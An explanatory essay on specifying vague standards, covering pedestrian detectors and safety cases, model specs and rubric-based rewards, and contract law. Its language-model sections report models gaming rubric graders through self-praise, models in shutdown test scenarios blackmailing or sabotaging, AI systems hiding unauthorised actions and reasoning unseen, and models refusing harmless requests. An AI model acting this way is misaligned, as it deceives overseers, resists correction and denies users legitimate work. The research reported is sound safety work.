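|---|---|---|---|
| Fine day | 40% | 90% | 80% |
| Fine night | 30% | 85% | 85% |
| Rainy day | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| Rainy night | 10% | 85% | 85% |

With separate targets, a detector can't make up for poor results in one condition with good results in others. If pedestrians are spread across the conditions in the same proportions as the images, the four pedestrian targets average 88 per cent. A detector could reach that average by classifying 92 per cent of pedestrians correctly in the other conditions and only 52 per cent on rainy nights.

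Two features with two values each make four conditions, but real roads have many more. Kuwajima and colleagues point to CV-HAZOP, the hazard catalogue that Hu and colleagues used, which had 1,469 entries at the time. Testing every pair would mean more than a million combinations. Traffic also changes after testing, so the developer has to keep comparing the test images with what the cars encounter.

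Berry describes a related method by Rahimi and colleagues, who use the Web to build a benchmark for words that are hard to specify. Their example specification requires a detector to find pedestrians on foot, on scooters and in wheelchairs. Berry finds it unclear how they derive such a specification. Still, a list like this has an advantage over 100,000 photographs, because a regulator can read it and ask why it leaves out road workers in manholes.

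When data serve as the specification, the people who label the data write that specification, so their methods matter. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) cites a study that used labels from three retinal specialists. The researchers produced one set of labels by majority vote, then a second by having the same specialists settle their disagreements through adjudication. The same model made 30 per cent fewer errors with the second set.

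### Partial specifications

Salay and Czarnecki want engineers to specify the data but also to write down whatever they can say about all pedestrians. Such statements may be incomplete, but each one covers an unlimited number of images. They come in several forms:

- A sufficient condition picks out definite pedestrians, such as anything standing up with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, all properly connected.
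- A necessary condition rules things out. Anything eight feet tall or more is not a pedestrian.
- An invariant is a change that should leave the answer alone, as in metamorphic testing. If F is the classifier and g moves everything in image I one pixel to the right, then F(g(I)) = F(I).
- A condition on context uses the surroundings. A human figure in a shop window may be a mannequin.

Engineers can use these statements to look for gaps in the training data, to penalise violations during training, and to check the detector's output on the road. For example, if the detector reports a nine-foot pedestrian, the report is probably wrong.

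Salay and Czarnecki say that the first two conditions hold only "with high likelihood", and exceptions are easy to find. A statue meets the sufficient condition, and a performer on stilts fails the necessary one. Neither condition classifies a person in a wheelchair, who is under eight feet tall but not standing.

The sufficient condition also has what Salay and Czarnecki call a grounding problem. It defines "pedestrian" using "leg", "arm", "torso" and "head", and nobody can define those in terms of pixels either. Jackson's ground terms work because a human reader can apply them to the world, but when a computer checks an image, no person is there to apply them. Salay and Czarnecki suggest describing the body as a jointed outline that a program can try to fit to the image. People can inspect the outline and see roughly what it allows. This reduces the reliance on examples, though a program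 still has to learn part of the outline from them.

### From crashes to missed frames

A requirement for the whole car is often easier to state than one for its detector. "Keep a safe distance from anything in the road" refers only to positions and movements, and engineers can work backwards from it to what the detector must do. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) sets out a way of doing this as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Earlier safety cases might contain a limit on crashes for the car and an accuracy target for the detector without showing how the detector's accuracy affected the number of crashes.

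Their worked example is a car approaching a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h. Its lidar produces ten frames a second, and a learned detector looks for vehicles in each frame. The argument runs as follows:

1. Physics and simulation show that the shortest dangerous interruption in braking lasts 0.48 seconds, or five frames.
2. The car's tracking software remembers a vehicle until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. The detector must therefore miss the stopped vehicle at least 14 times to cause a crash.
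3. In recordings from around Karlsruhe, the detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2 per cent of ordinary frames and 4.5 per cent of crowded ones. To allow for sampling error, the calculation uses 6.7 and 11 per cent.
4. An approach lasts at most 55 frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of 14 or more is about 1 in 87,000 in ordinary scenes and 1 in 490 in crowded ones.
5. Weighting these by how common each kind of scene is gives an upper limit of about one crash in 10,000 approaches.

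The detector's target now depends on the harm its errors can do. Missing a vehicle in another lane does not count here, and neither does missing the vehicle ahead for half a second. If the team retrains the detector, they only have to repeat the measurements in step 3 and the calculations after them.

Crowded scenes make up about 3.5 per cent of the recordings but contribute nearly nine-tenths of the calculated risk. The detector did no worse in these scenes, but the researchers had only 67 crowded frames to test, so they had to allow for a much higher miss rate than they saw. Collecting more such frames might reduce the calculated risk more than improving the detector would.

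A regulator would not accept the limit. The example assumes one such approach every 500 metres, so one crash in 10,000 approaches is one crash every 5,000 km. Most of the assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, and the true crash rate could be far lower.

However, the assumption that misses are independent is optimistic. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that it suits typical vehicles, but that a detector that misses an unusual one will probably keep missing it. Suppose one stopped vehicle in 1,000 looks so unusual that the detector always misses it. The risk is then at least one crash in 1,000 approaches, ten times the calculated limit. To correct for this, someone has to specify which vehicles are too unusual for the detector to recognize, which is no easier than specifying what a vehicle looks like.

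A complete safety case would repeat the argument for every dangerous situation. Salay and colleagues suggest starting from a US government list of situations that account for 99.4 per cent of reported crashes involving light vehicles. The list is based on crashes by human drivers, so it may not cover the crashes of driverless cars as well. A driverless car might, for example, fail to notice an overturned lorry in daylight, which human drivers seldom do.

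### Limiting and monitoring the car

Developers can also make the problem smaller by restricting where the car drives. Burton and colleagues describe motorway systems that operate only on certain stretches, in limited weather and without overtaking, while a driver stands by. Driverless cars in cities keep to areas for which the developer has detailed maps and test data. In the Zave–Jackson formula, the developer leaves S unchanged and makes D true by keeping the car away from places where D would be false. As a result, passengers cannot go everywhere. The restriction works well for snow and unmapped roads, which it can exclude, but not for a child on a toy tractor, who could appear on any street.

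Another safeguard is a monitor, a separate component that detects unsafe behaviour and intervenes. A monitor for a factory robot can be very simple. Ferreira and colleagues describe one that compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle its laser has found. But a monitor for a pedestrian detector has to identify the detector's errors, and to do that reliably it would need to recognise pedestrians itself.

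Researchers have built many monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs. A network trained on a fixed list of categories that does not include dogs cannot correctly identify a dog crossing the road, but a monitor might notice that the image differs from the training data. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a network may handle an unfamiliar scene correctly and get a familiar one wrong, so they recommend judging monitors by how many wrong answers they catch. This requires labelled examples of wrong answers, which developers may not have for situations nobody foresaw.

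### What guidance and standards ask for

AMLAS, the guidance by Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York, combines several of these methods. Developers follow six stages to get from the whole system's safety requirements to a safety case for the learned component. In one example, when a car is 50 metres from a crossing, its detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions. Detectors usually mark what they find with a rectangle called a bounding box, so the requirement becomes that no box may be more than 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole pedestrian.

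An engineer can check this requirement to the pixel, but meeting it ensures little on its own. A detector that drew boxes around people's heads would pass, and so would one that drew no boxes. Hawkins and colleagues add other requirements, such as identifying anyone present in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 93 per cent. If people appear in 5 per cent of frames and engineers count accuracy over all frames, a detector that never reports anybody scores 95 per cent and so meets this requirement. Hawkins and colleagues warn in their guidance against relying too much on a single measure, and note that misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 does less harm than misreading it as 70.

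AMLAS also calls for data requirements, including labelling instructions. In one example, labellers must record each pedestrian's position as the point closest to the roadway. The same instructions could specify how to label a child on a toy tractor, so that a reviewer could find and challenge that decision.

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, apply the method to stop signs. They start from the number of signs a car could acceptably miss in 1,000 miles, then consider how many signs it will pass and how many frames will show each one. Their detector must find a sign in 95 per cent of frames within 80 metres, place it within 1.2 metres of its true position, and report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1 per cent of frames. A recall of 95 per cent can be enough because the car sees each sign many times. At 30 frames a second,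 the 1 per cent limit would allow up to 18 false signs a minute, so it is acceptable only if the braking software does not act on a single frame.

Paterson and colleagues then replace all three targets with one combined score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, lighting, obstruction and damage to the sign. Their table of conditions allows 1,728 combinations. They say the developer has to show that meeting this proxy guarantees the three original targets.

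The international standards divide failures by cause, as *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a camera that stops working. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough, such as a detector that has never learned to recognise toy tractors. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adapts both to components that use AI. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving a component's safety requirements partly from a definition of the inputs it should handle and partly from weaknesses found in use. The specification can therefore grow after the car is on the road, as people come across cases they had not thought of.

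The standards describe what kind of argument to make, but engineers are still working out what evidence is good enough. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) conclude that safety arguments for autonomous AI systems have gaps that arguments for conventional systems do not. They think combining extensions to existing methods "may go some way" to reducing these gaps. In September 2026, Automotive Testing Technology International reported on a project between the University of York and the test-equipment maker Keysight to find ways to produce evidence for ISO/PAS 8800 that an auditor can check.

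Carmakers have begun to consider putting language models in vehicles, and the requirements for these models go well beyond recognising objects. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds that ISO/PAS 8800 gives only a few short sections to value alignment, meaning whether a system acts on the values people want it to. One of the methods it suggests is reward modelling, which relies on people's judgements of the results.

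## Can judgement be turned into written rules for language models?

Reward models let developers train a language model on people's ratings without anybody writing down what makes an answer good. Developers still collect ratings, but the largest developers now also publish long documents about how their models should behave. Some also have a model grade answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria.

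One reason is that a rating contains very little information. Someone who gives an answer a thumbs down may have found it wrong, rude or too long, and the developer can only guess which. *ValiAssist* (Tang, Abulikemu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for teachers who check AI-written comments on students' programs. Scores from a model are no easier to interpret. In an example from *Who's Keeping Score?*, GPT-4.1 rated the injuries of patients in a simulated disaster and gave the highest severity, 4, to a child who had a pulse and made eye contact but was bleeding from the ears. Clinicians had given the child a 2. A doctor can't tell from the two numbers whether the model ignored the child's breathing rate or put too much weight on the bleeding.

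Ratings also leave people without a readable standard to debate, because once a reward model has learned from them, the standard exists only as a huge set of numbers that nobody can read. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that people need a published description of the intended behaviour so that they can tell whether a strange answer is a bug or the company's choice, and object if it was a choice.

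### Three kinds of written standard

Developers use written standards in training in several ways, which Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, review. The simplest standard is a list of principles, which Anthropic calls a constitution. It introduced the method in 2022, and has taken principles from sources as different as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Training has two stages:

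1. The model answers a request, criticises its own answer in the light of a principle, and rewrites it. Developers then train the model on the rewritten answers.
2. A model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better. These choices replace some of the human comparisons that a reward model would otherwise learn from.

Anthropic's current constitution is a much longer document, which explains how its model Claude should act and why.

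OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, is closer to a legal code. It has a small number of hard rules that no user can override, such as a ban on helping to make a bomb. Most of the rest are defaults that a user can override, as when someone asks the model to make fun of them despite the default against abuse. The model can adjust its tone to the context without being told, but a user has to ask explicitly before it sets aside a default such as truthfulness.

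For grey areas, the Model Spec lists considerations to balance. A model that acts on a user's behalf should prefer steps it can reverse and avoid unpleasant surprises, but it should also finish the job reasonably quickly. The document also gives pairs of good and bad answers to difficult requests. In one pair, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The good answer provides the plan, and the bad one begins with ethical questions.

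OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for people to read, and says no single method can teach a model everything in it. One method OpenAI uses, deliberative alignment, trains a model to reason through the written safety rules before answering.

A rubric covers a narrower task. In Rule Based Rewards, a 2024 method, developers break a policy into yes-or-no statements such as "contains profanity". A model checks each statement, and the results become part of the reward. Developers can also write a separate rubric for each request, so a medical question and a poem have different criteria.

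### Scoring an answer with a rubric

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, and the model writes two answers:

- **Answer A:** Blot the wine with a cloth and cool water, hand-wash the jumper with wool detergent, and dry it flat.
- **Answer B:** Blot the wine with a cloth and cool water. Test any stain remover on a hidden patch. Then tumble-dry the jumper on high heat.

A second model grades them with this rubric:

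| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to blot the stain | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Tells the user to use cool water | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Tells the user to test stain removers on a hidden patch | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Is under 60 words | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recommends chlorine bleach | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **8** | **10** |

The reward is the total divided by the maximum of 10, so A gets 0.8 and B gets 1. Training on this rubric would push the model towards B, even though anyone who follows B will probably shrink their jumper badly in the dryer.

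Someone who has shrunk a jumper would see the problem immediately and could add a penalty for recommending heat, just as an optician who sees a design for a lens 20 metres thick can add a limit on thickness. The model might then tell people to hang the wet jumper on a line, which stretches it, and still get full marks.

Adding up points also gives each criterion the same weight in every case. Experts who tried Attune, the scoring tool presented in *Who's Keeping Score?*, disagreed about whether this made sense. A teaching assistant wanted to grade essays this way, with two points for reflecting on personal experience and minus one for each grammatical error. An emergency surgeon did not want to rate patients this way, because altered consciousness matters more after an alcohol overdose than after an injury. A rubric can express that only with a separate line for each combination of symptom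 and cause, which soon makes it long.

Rubrics have still worked well as rewards. Gunjal and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. They tested the medical models on HealthBench, which grades answers against criteria that doctors wrote. The best method scored up to about 30 per cent higher, in relative terms, than training on a single overall mark from a model grader. Because HealthBench also uses rubrics, some of that gain may reflect skill at satisfying rubrics rather than better medical advice.

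*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025) reports a gain of about five points on open-ended tasks from only about 5,000 training examples. It also reports that the model learned to exploit the rubrics by praising the user's question at the start of a response and its own answer at the end. The researchers had to write another rubric to penalise both habits.

Answer B exploits a gap in the criteria, while self-praise exploits a weakness in the grader. *Who's Keeping Score?* cites research showing that model graders are influenced by an answer's length and position, favour their own writing, and often depart from the rubric in unpredictable ways. A developer who trains on rubrics therefore relies on two proxies, the list of criteria and the grader's reading of it, and a model can learn to exploit weaknesses in both.

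### How often the text decides the case

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the longer documents settle hard cases. They started from 3,307 values that an earlier study had found in Claude's conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests that forced a choice between the two values in each pair. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board, without any caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50 per cent. They also generated versions in which the user strongly favoured one value. This produced more than 410,000 requests, from which they picked a varied set of about 300,000.

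Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Claude 4 Opus then scored how far each answer favoured each value, from 0 for strongly opposing it to 6 for strongly favouring it. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the twelve scores for whichever value the models differed on more. They counted 1.5 or more as high. Six scores of 2 and six of 5, for example, give a standard deviation of 1.5. More than 220,000 requests produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 produced it among most of them.

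Models from different companies might disagree because their developers want different things. But five of the models came from OpenAI and were supposed to follow the same Model Spec. Three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the whole document and decided by majority whether each of the five models' answers complied:

| 1,000 requests chosen from | All five answers complied | No answer clearly complied |
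|---|---|---|
| All the requests | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| Those with high disagreement among the twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| Those with high disagreement among OpenAI's five | 17.9% | 5.1% |

If five models try different approaches and none complies, the rules may not allow any acceptable answer. Zhang and colleagues found such conflicts. When a request has both legitimate and dangerous uses, a model that helps may break a safety rule, and one that refuses breaks the rule to "assume best intentions". In another case, a user asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions. One model stressed fairness and another stressed the market. Both answers broke the rule to keep an objective point of view, and it isn't clear what an objective answer would have been.

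Some of these failures may come from the models rather than the text. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues see a tension between factual accuracy and the rule that the model should present any point of view. But they also note that the request closely resembles the tobacco example, which suggests that the text did cover this case and the models failed to follow it.

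OpenAI accepts that its models do not fully follow the Model Spec. Training can lag behind revisions or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it can never cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. In OpenAI's own tests, compliance rose from 72 per cent for GPT-4o to 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87 per cent for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Part of the rise was expected, since the Model Spec had changed after the older models were trained.

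The three judges often disagreed about what the text meant. Any two of them agreed on 68 to 77 per cent of 5,000 answers, compared with just over half expected by chance. One user asked for a home-schooling science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the model supplied it. o3 passed the answer because nothing in it was false, but Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out well-established theories made it less factual.

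Another user asked the model to retell a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in Gen-Z slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini approved of the refusal, citing a passage that lets the model push back like a conscientious employee. Claude objected to it, citing a passage that lets users transform their own material. Both passages are in the document, so rereading it would not settle the disagreement.

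Written rules can also be too loose to separate good answers from mediocre ones. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some suggested safer ways to stay protected and others offered nothing, but the judges passed them all. A person comparing two of these answers would probably pick the more helpful one within seconds, which is a good reason to keep collecting comparisons.

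Zhang and colleagues deliberately wrote difficult requests, so their figures do not measure how often the Model Spec fails in ordinary use. They also tested the April 2025 version, with models that are now old. Their method is more useful for finding passages that need work. If several judges read a rule differently, its writers can define a term or add an example.

### Teaching the reasons

When written rules leave a choice open, models rely on what they learned in training. In the difficult cases that Zhang and colleagues studied, Claude models tended to emphasise ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI models efficiency. Developers therefore want models to apply what they learn in training to cases that no document mentions.

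Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared ways of doing this at Anthropic. They used fictional scenarios in which a model has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one, the model reads a company's emails, learns that it faces shutdown, and discovers that the person responsible is having an affair. The researchers checked how often it resorted to blackmail. Two similar scenarios tempted it to sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of trials on average. The table shows what happened after further training (a token is a word or part of one):

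| Training material | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also discusses its ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations advising users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice in the last row was least like the test, because the user had to make the decision and the model only discussed it. It still worked as well as 28 times as much material that closely resembled the test. It also produced the best overall result on a broader automated audit, where training on the test-like dilemmas had brought no improvement.

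Anthropic had already seen in a released model the weakness of training on cases that resemble the tests. After it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas of this kind, the model almost stopped blackmailing people. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

The written constitution helped produce the examples. Claude drafted each piece of advice, then rewrote it after rereading the conversation with the relevant section of the constitution. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on the unrevised drafts, it misbehaved 19 per cent of the time. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

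Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, offer a clue to why such documents help. They trained models on texts discussing a specification before giving them examples of good behaviour. Two models shown the same examples could adopt different values if the earlier texts had discussed different specifications. As with Goodman's emeralds, the examples fitted more than one rule, and the texts influenced which one a model learned.

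It is less certain that the reasons themselves made the difference in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments. The amount of material did not explain the result, since cutting every set to 8,000 conversations gave similar figures. But the researchers got answers with reasons by giving the model extra instructions about matters such as honesty, established norms and deferring to people, so the resulting conversations may have differed in other ways too. Most of the experiments also used mid-sized or small models, and the researchers say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations they did not test.

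Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) was less encouraging about the same company's models in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Kutasov and colleagues show that some kinds of training generalise much better than others, but most may still not generalise well enough.

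Developers also cannot assume that a model's stated reasons are the ones it acted on. Kutasov and colleagues trained on explanations written for the user, not on the model's private reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a judge who reads only what the model writes may miss more of what led to a decision.

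### Drawing rules out of judgements

Developers can also start with judgements about particular cases and look for the rules behind them. This suits people whose criteria change as they grade.

ValiAssist helps teachers turn their corrections to AI-written comments on students' programs into written rules. When a teacher corrects one comment, the tool suggests a rule that would make the same correction elsewhere. For example, a teacher might add an invitation to office hours to a comment on a very poor program. The tool could then propose adding an invitation whenever the code has severe problems and the comment does not mention office hours. The teacher can edit the rule, see which other comments it would change, and mark phrases that the rule should or should not count.

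A correction contains more information than a rating because it shows what should change, but it does not show when to make the same change again, and the tool often gets this wrong. In a test on 240 cases, its rules were right about whether a comment needed changing 68 per cent of the time, and missed about three in ten of the comments that needed it. A language model working from a written description of what the teacher wanted missed only 1 per cent of those, but about four in ten of the comments it flagged needed no change.

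Tang and colleagues then had 16 experienced instructors use both ValiAssist and a version with criteria in ordinary English. With ValiAssist, the finished comments met 91 per cent of the instructors' own criteria, compared with 57 per cent for the other version. When given faulty criteria to repair, the instructors got them right 77 per cent of the time with ValiAssist and 32 per cent without it. The instructors got what they had asked for, but these figures don't show whether students would learn more from the comments.

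Much of the improvement seems to have come from continued checking. Instructors using ValiAssist applied their rules, looked at the results, revised the rules, and applied them again. With the plain-English version, one instructor wrote five criteria, never looked at them again, and went on accepting comments that broke most of them. Five of the 16 instructors still preferred to create criteria by describing them because this gave them more freedom.

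Attune starts from a language model's judgements instead of a person's. The model compares pairs of records, such as patients or essays, and gives its reasons for each choice. The tool collects these reasons into a list of criteria and assigns the records scores that contradict as few comparisons as possible. It then looks for rules that describe the records with each score. A user can drag a record to another score, edit a rule or add a criterion, and the tool recalculates the rest.

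Eight experts in medicine, law, education and AI evaluation tried it. They checked individual records against their own opinions, and most changed the list of criteria, with five adding to it and five deleting from it. The surgeon, for example, added the patient's age, because losing blood is more dangerous for a child. Another participant deleted a criterion about lease agreements that applied to only one lease. Some had trouble understanding criteria the model had written, such as "number of relevant examples".

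After this first check, the experts rarely went back to the criteria. Some felt reassured that the list was complete when a criterion they added applied to none of the records. This was weak evidence of completeness, since the criterion might have been irrelevant to those records. Attune can find only features that appear in the records it compares, so a carmaker using it on ordinary street scenes would get no criterion for toy tractors.

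*Who's Keeping Score?* also warns that the model's reasons are rationalisations after the fact and may not be what caused its choices. The criteria are useful for adjusting the scores, but a user who reads them as an explanation may trust the scores too much.

The researchers also tested how much official scoring rules helped Attune. With the rules for rating disaster patients, its scores matched the experts' in 86 per cent of cases, up from 60 per cent without them. With the official guidelines for grading essays, the figure rose from 18 to only 58 per cent. Telling the tool how many essays should get each grade, without any guidelines, worked slightly better, at 61 per cent. Rules for sorting injured patients have to work quickly in an emergency, so they rely on signs such as breathing and pulse. An essay's persuasiveness is harder to break down into such signs.

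### Rules or trained judgement?

The best argument for written rules is that people outside the company can read them before anything goes wrong. OpenAI also argues that more intelligent models will still need such rules, because intelligence alone does not determine how to trade one value against another. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, the model would decide what that means in every case. OpenAI also found that its staff could often agree once they had written down a trade-off precisely, much as Gilb would have expected.

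Firm rules make most sense where a wrong exception would do far more harm than a wrong refusal, such as with requests for bomb-making instructions. But wrong refusals also do harm. Zhang and colleagues found models refusing to write ordinary code because it used a feature of the Rust programming language called "unsafe". A safety filter on Claude 4 Opus also blocked a request for a study plan in synthetic biology. Someone who knew the subject would have recognised either request as harmless.

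Trained judgement could handle such cases better, and it does not depend on anyone foreseeing them. OpenAI itself doubts that rules can capture everything that matters, such as how to express uncertainty or keep track of what a user wants over a long task. But nobody can look up what a trained model will do, so the developer has to test it on a finite number of cases. Good results on familiar cases can be misleading, as they were for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

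Developers can use both written rules and examples. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the constitution was most useful as a guide for writing better examples, and the model learned its judgement from those. A constitution can serve this purpose without deciding every case, but people still have to judge whether the examples are good and whether the model behaves well in new situations.

OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a written constitution, which needs later rulings to deal with unforeseen cases, much as the *Miller* test still needed jurors. But a developer can try thousands of imaginary cases before they affect anyone. If OpenAI decides that the model should rewrite the great-grandmother's story, it can publish the request as an example, so that readers can see and criticise the decision. A company that relied only on ratings could train its model to give the same answer, but outsiders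 could not tell whether the company had intended it.

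## Who is liable when the standard was never written down?

When a buyer refuses a delivery or a product injures somebody, a court has to decide the case even if nobody wrote down what the product should do. In a contract dispute, the outcome depends heavily on whose judgement the parties agreed to accept. A pedestrian hit by a car made no such agreement, so courts applying product liability law consider how safe the public can expect the car to be.

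### When the buyer has to be satisfied

In the 1870s a man named Gibson persuaded a father, Cranage, to order a large portrait of his dead daughter, copied from a small photograph. Cranage testified that Gibson had promised he would not have to take or pay for the portrait unless it satisfied him completely. Cranage refused the finished picture. Gibson could not get a clear explanation of what was wrong with it, but he had the artist change it anyway and then sued for the price. Cranage did not look at the new version until the trial, where he said it had the same faults.

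In *Gibson v. Cranage* (1878), Justice Marston ruled for the father, Cranage. Marston accepted that the portrait might be excellent and that Cranage ought to have liked it, but held that Cranage was "the only person who had the right to decide this question". Marston added that a buyer "might be unable to point out with clearness or certainty the defects".

A century later, General Motors (GM) rejected factory walls because of their appearance. GM had hired Baystone Construction to extend a Chevrolet plant in Indiana, and Baystone had hired Morin Building Products to put up aluminium walls with a finish to match those already there. The contract made the decision of GM's representative on "artistic effect" final and left any dispute about quality to GM. The finish looked uneven in bright sunlight from a sharp angle. Baystone replaced the walls and refused to pay Morin the remaining $23,000.

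In *Morin Building Products Company, Inc. v. Baystone Construction, Inc.* (1983), the trial judge told the jury to ask whether a reasonable owner would have been satisfied, and Morin won. Judge Richard Posner upheld the result. The contract specified unpainted "mill finish" aluminium, which the trade defines as uneven, and a buyer who cared about an even finish would probably have ordered painted walls.

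Posner relied on section 228 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of American contract law that judges often follow but don't have to. The section covers contracts in which one party has to pay only if satisfied. If "it is practicable to determine whether a reasonable person" in that party's position would be satisfied, courts prefer to read the contract as requiring payment when such a person would be. They apply the test of honest satisfaction, as in the portrait case, when the agreement leaves no doubt that the parties intended that test.

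To explain the difference, Posner imagined a steel plant whose manager rejects a shipment of pig iron because the lumps are not pretty. No supplier would have agreed to be paid on those terms, whatever the form contract said. But someone who orders a portrait wants one "that will please him rather than a jury". Posner thought the factory wall was more like the pig iron.

GM accepted the replacement wall, but there was evidence that it had the same stripes when seen from the same angle in the same light, so Posner concluded that GM's acceptance proved little about whether an even finish was possible. If the test had been honest satisfaction, a new jury would have had to decide whether GM's representative really disliked the first wall. The stripes on the second wall could have been evidence that the representative had some other motive, or only that people judge inconsistently, like the software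 maintainers who rejected about a third of the human patches their own projects had already merged.

### Paying for the right to be fussy

Posner argued that the reasonable-person test gives the parties what they would have chosen if they had foreseen the dispute. A supplier who accepts the risk of an arbitrary refusal will charge for it. Suppose a job costs $100,000 and nobody else will buy the result. To break even, the supplier has to charge $125,000 if an honest but fussy buyer refuses one job in five, but only about $105,000 if a reasonable buyer refuses one in twenty. GM would have had to pay the difference for the freedom to reject work that a reasonable buyer would accept, and Posner thought GM did not much want that freedom.

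Brewer doubts this in *Satisfaction and Posner's Morin Opinion* (2007). Posner had no evidence about what comparable contracts cost, and GM may have been powerful enough to impose its own taste without paying extra. The contract also stated that what was "usual or customary" in other buildings should not affect the decision. Brewer thinks this clause undermines Posner's argument, which depends on what buyers of factory walls usually want.

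Brewer also finds a problem in the Indiana rule that Posner applied. Indiana courts use the reasonable-person test for contracts about quality or usefulness and the honesty test for contracts about taste. A Bauhaus chair has to be both comfortable and beautiful, so both tests apply. Section 228 avoids this problem because the choice of test depends on whether a court can work out what would satisfy a reasonable person, whatever the contract is for.

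Parties can avoid much of this trouble by saying which test they want. In *Christie's Inc. v SWCA, Inc* (Ramos, 2008), the auction house Christie's had sold a $5 million bronze head as a Picasso, then cancelled the sale because it suspected the head was an unauthorised copy of another cast. Its contract with the dealer allowed it to cancel if it "reasonably" determined that the sale might expose it to legal claims. Ramos held that this wording required reasonable grounds, whereas a contract in an earlier case had left the decision to the auction house's "sole discretion". The doubts about the bronze seemed to rest largely on rumour, but Ramos left the question of whether they were reasonable for trial.

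A contract can also name an outside judge. The teaching materials in Open Casebook's *Breach* reprint examples from the *Restatement* in which a builder gets paid only if the owner's architect is satisfied. If the architect honestly refuses approval, the builder gets nothing, even if other experts think the work is good. But if the architect doesn't inspect the work properly, or makes a gross mistake about the facts, the builder gets paid as long as the architect ought reasonably to have been satisfied. These rules suit the panel that a carmaker might appoint to decide who counts as a pedestrian. The panel's honest verdict would stand unless its members hadn't reviewed the pictures properly, for example if they had only glanced at ten out of a thousand.

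### Contracts by example

Merchants can also agree on something they cannot describe by pointing to a sample. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in almost every American state, a sample that forms part of the basis of the bargain creates a warranty that all the goods will match it, according to USLegal's *Sale by Sample Law and Legal Definition*. The seller need not have used the word "warranty". In *Drummond v. Van Ingen*, an 1887 English case about cloth, Lord Macnaghten said that merchants use samples because they show what may be "difficult or impossible to express in words". The New York judge Martin later quoted the passage.

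The parties have to agree on what the sample is for. The court in *L. A. Lockwood Jr. Inc. v. E. Gross Co* (1923) quoted a rule that the seller must show the sample as a standard of quality, not merely to suggest the kind of goods on offer. The parties may still disagree about how closely the goods must match it. In *J. W. Anderson Company v. Tomlinson Chair Manufacturing Company* (1934), a North Carolina trial judge told the jury that the goods need only be "reasonably similar" to the sample. The state's supreme court ruled that this was too loose if the exact quality, design or colour was essential to the deal.

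A sample can also have the same hidden fault as the goods. The cloth in *Drummond* matched its sample, but both had a weakness that an ordinary inspection would not have revealed and that made them unsuitable for coats. The manufacturer still lost because, according to a note in *Harvard Law Review Volume 1*, the court held that selling by sample did not remove the implied promise that cloth of that kind would be fit for its ordinary use. Buyers of AI systems need similar protection, because a system with a serious flaw can still produce a hundred good sample answers.

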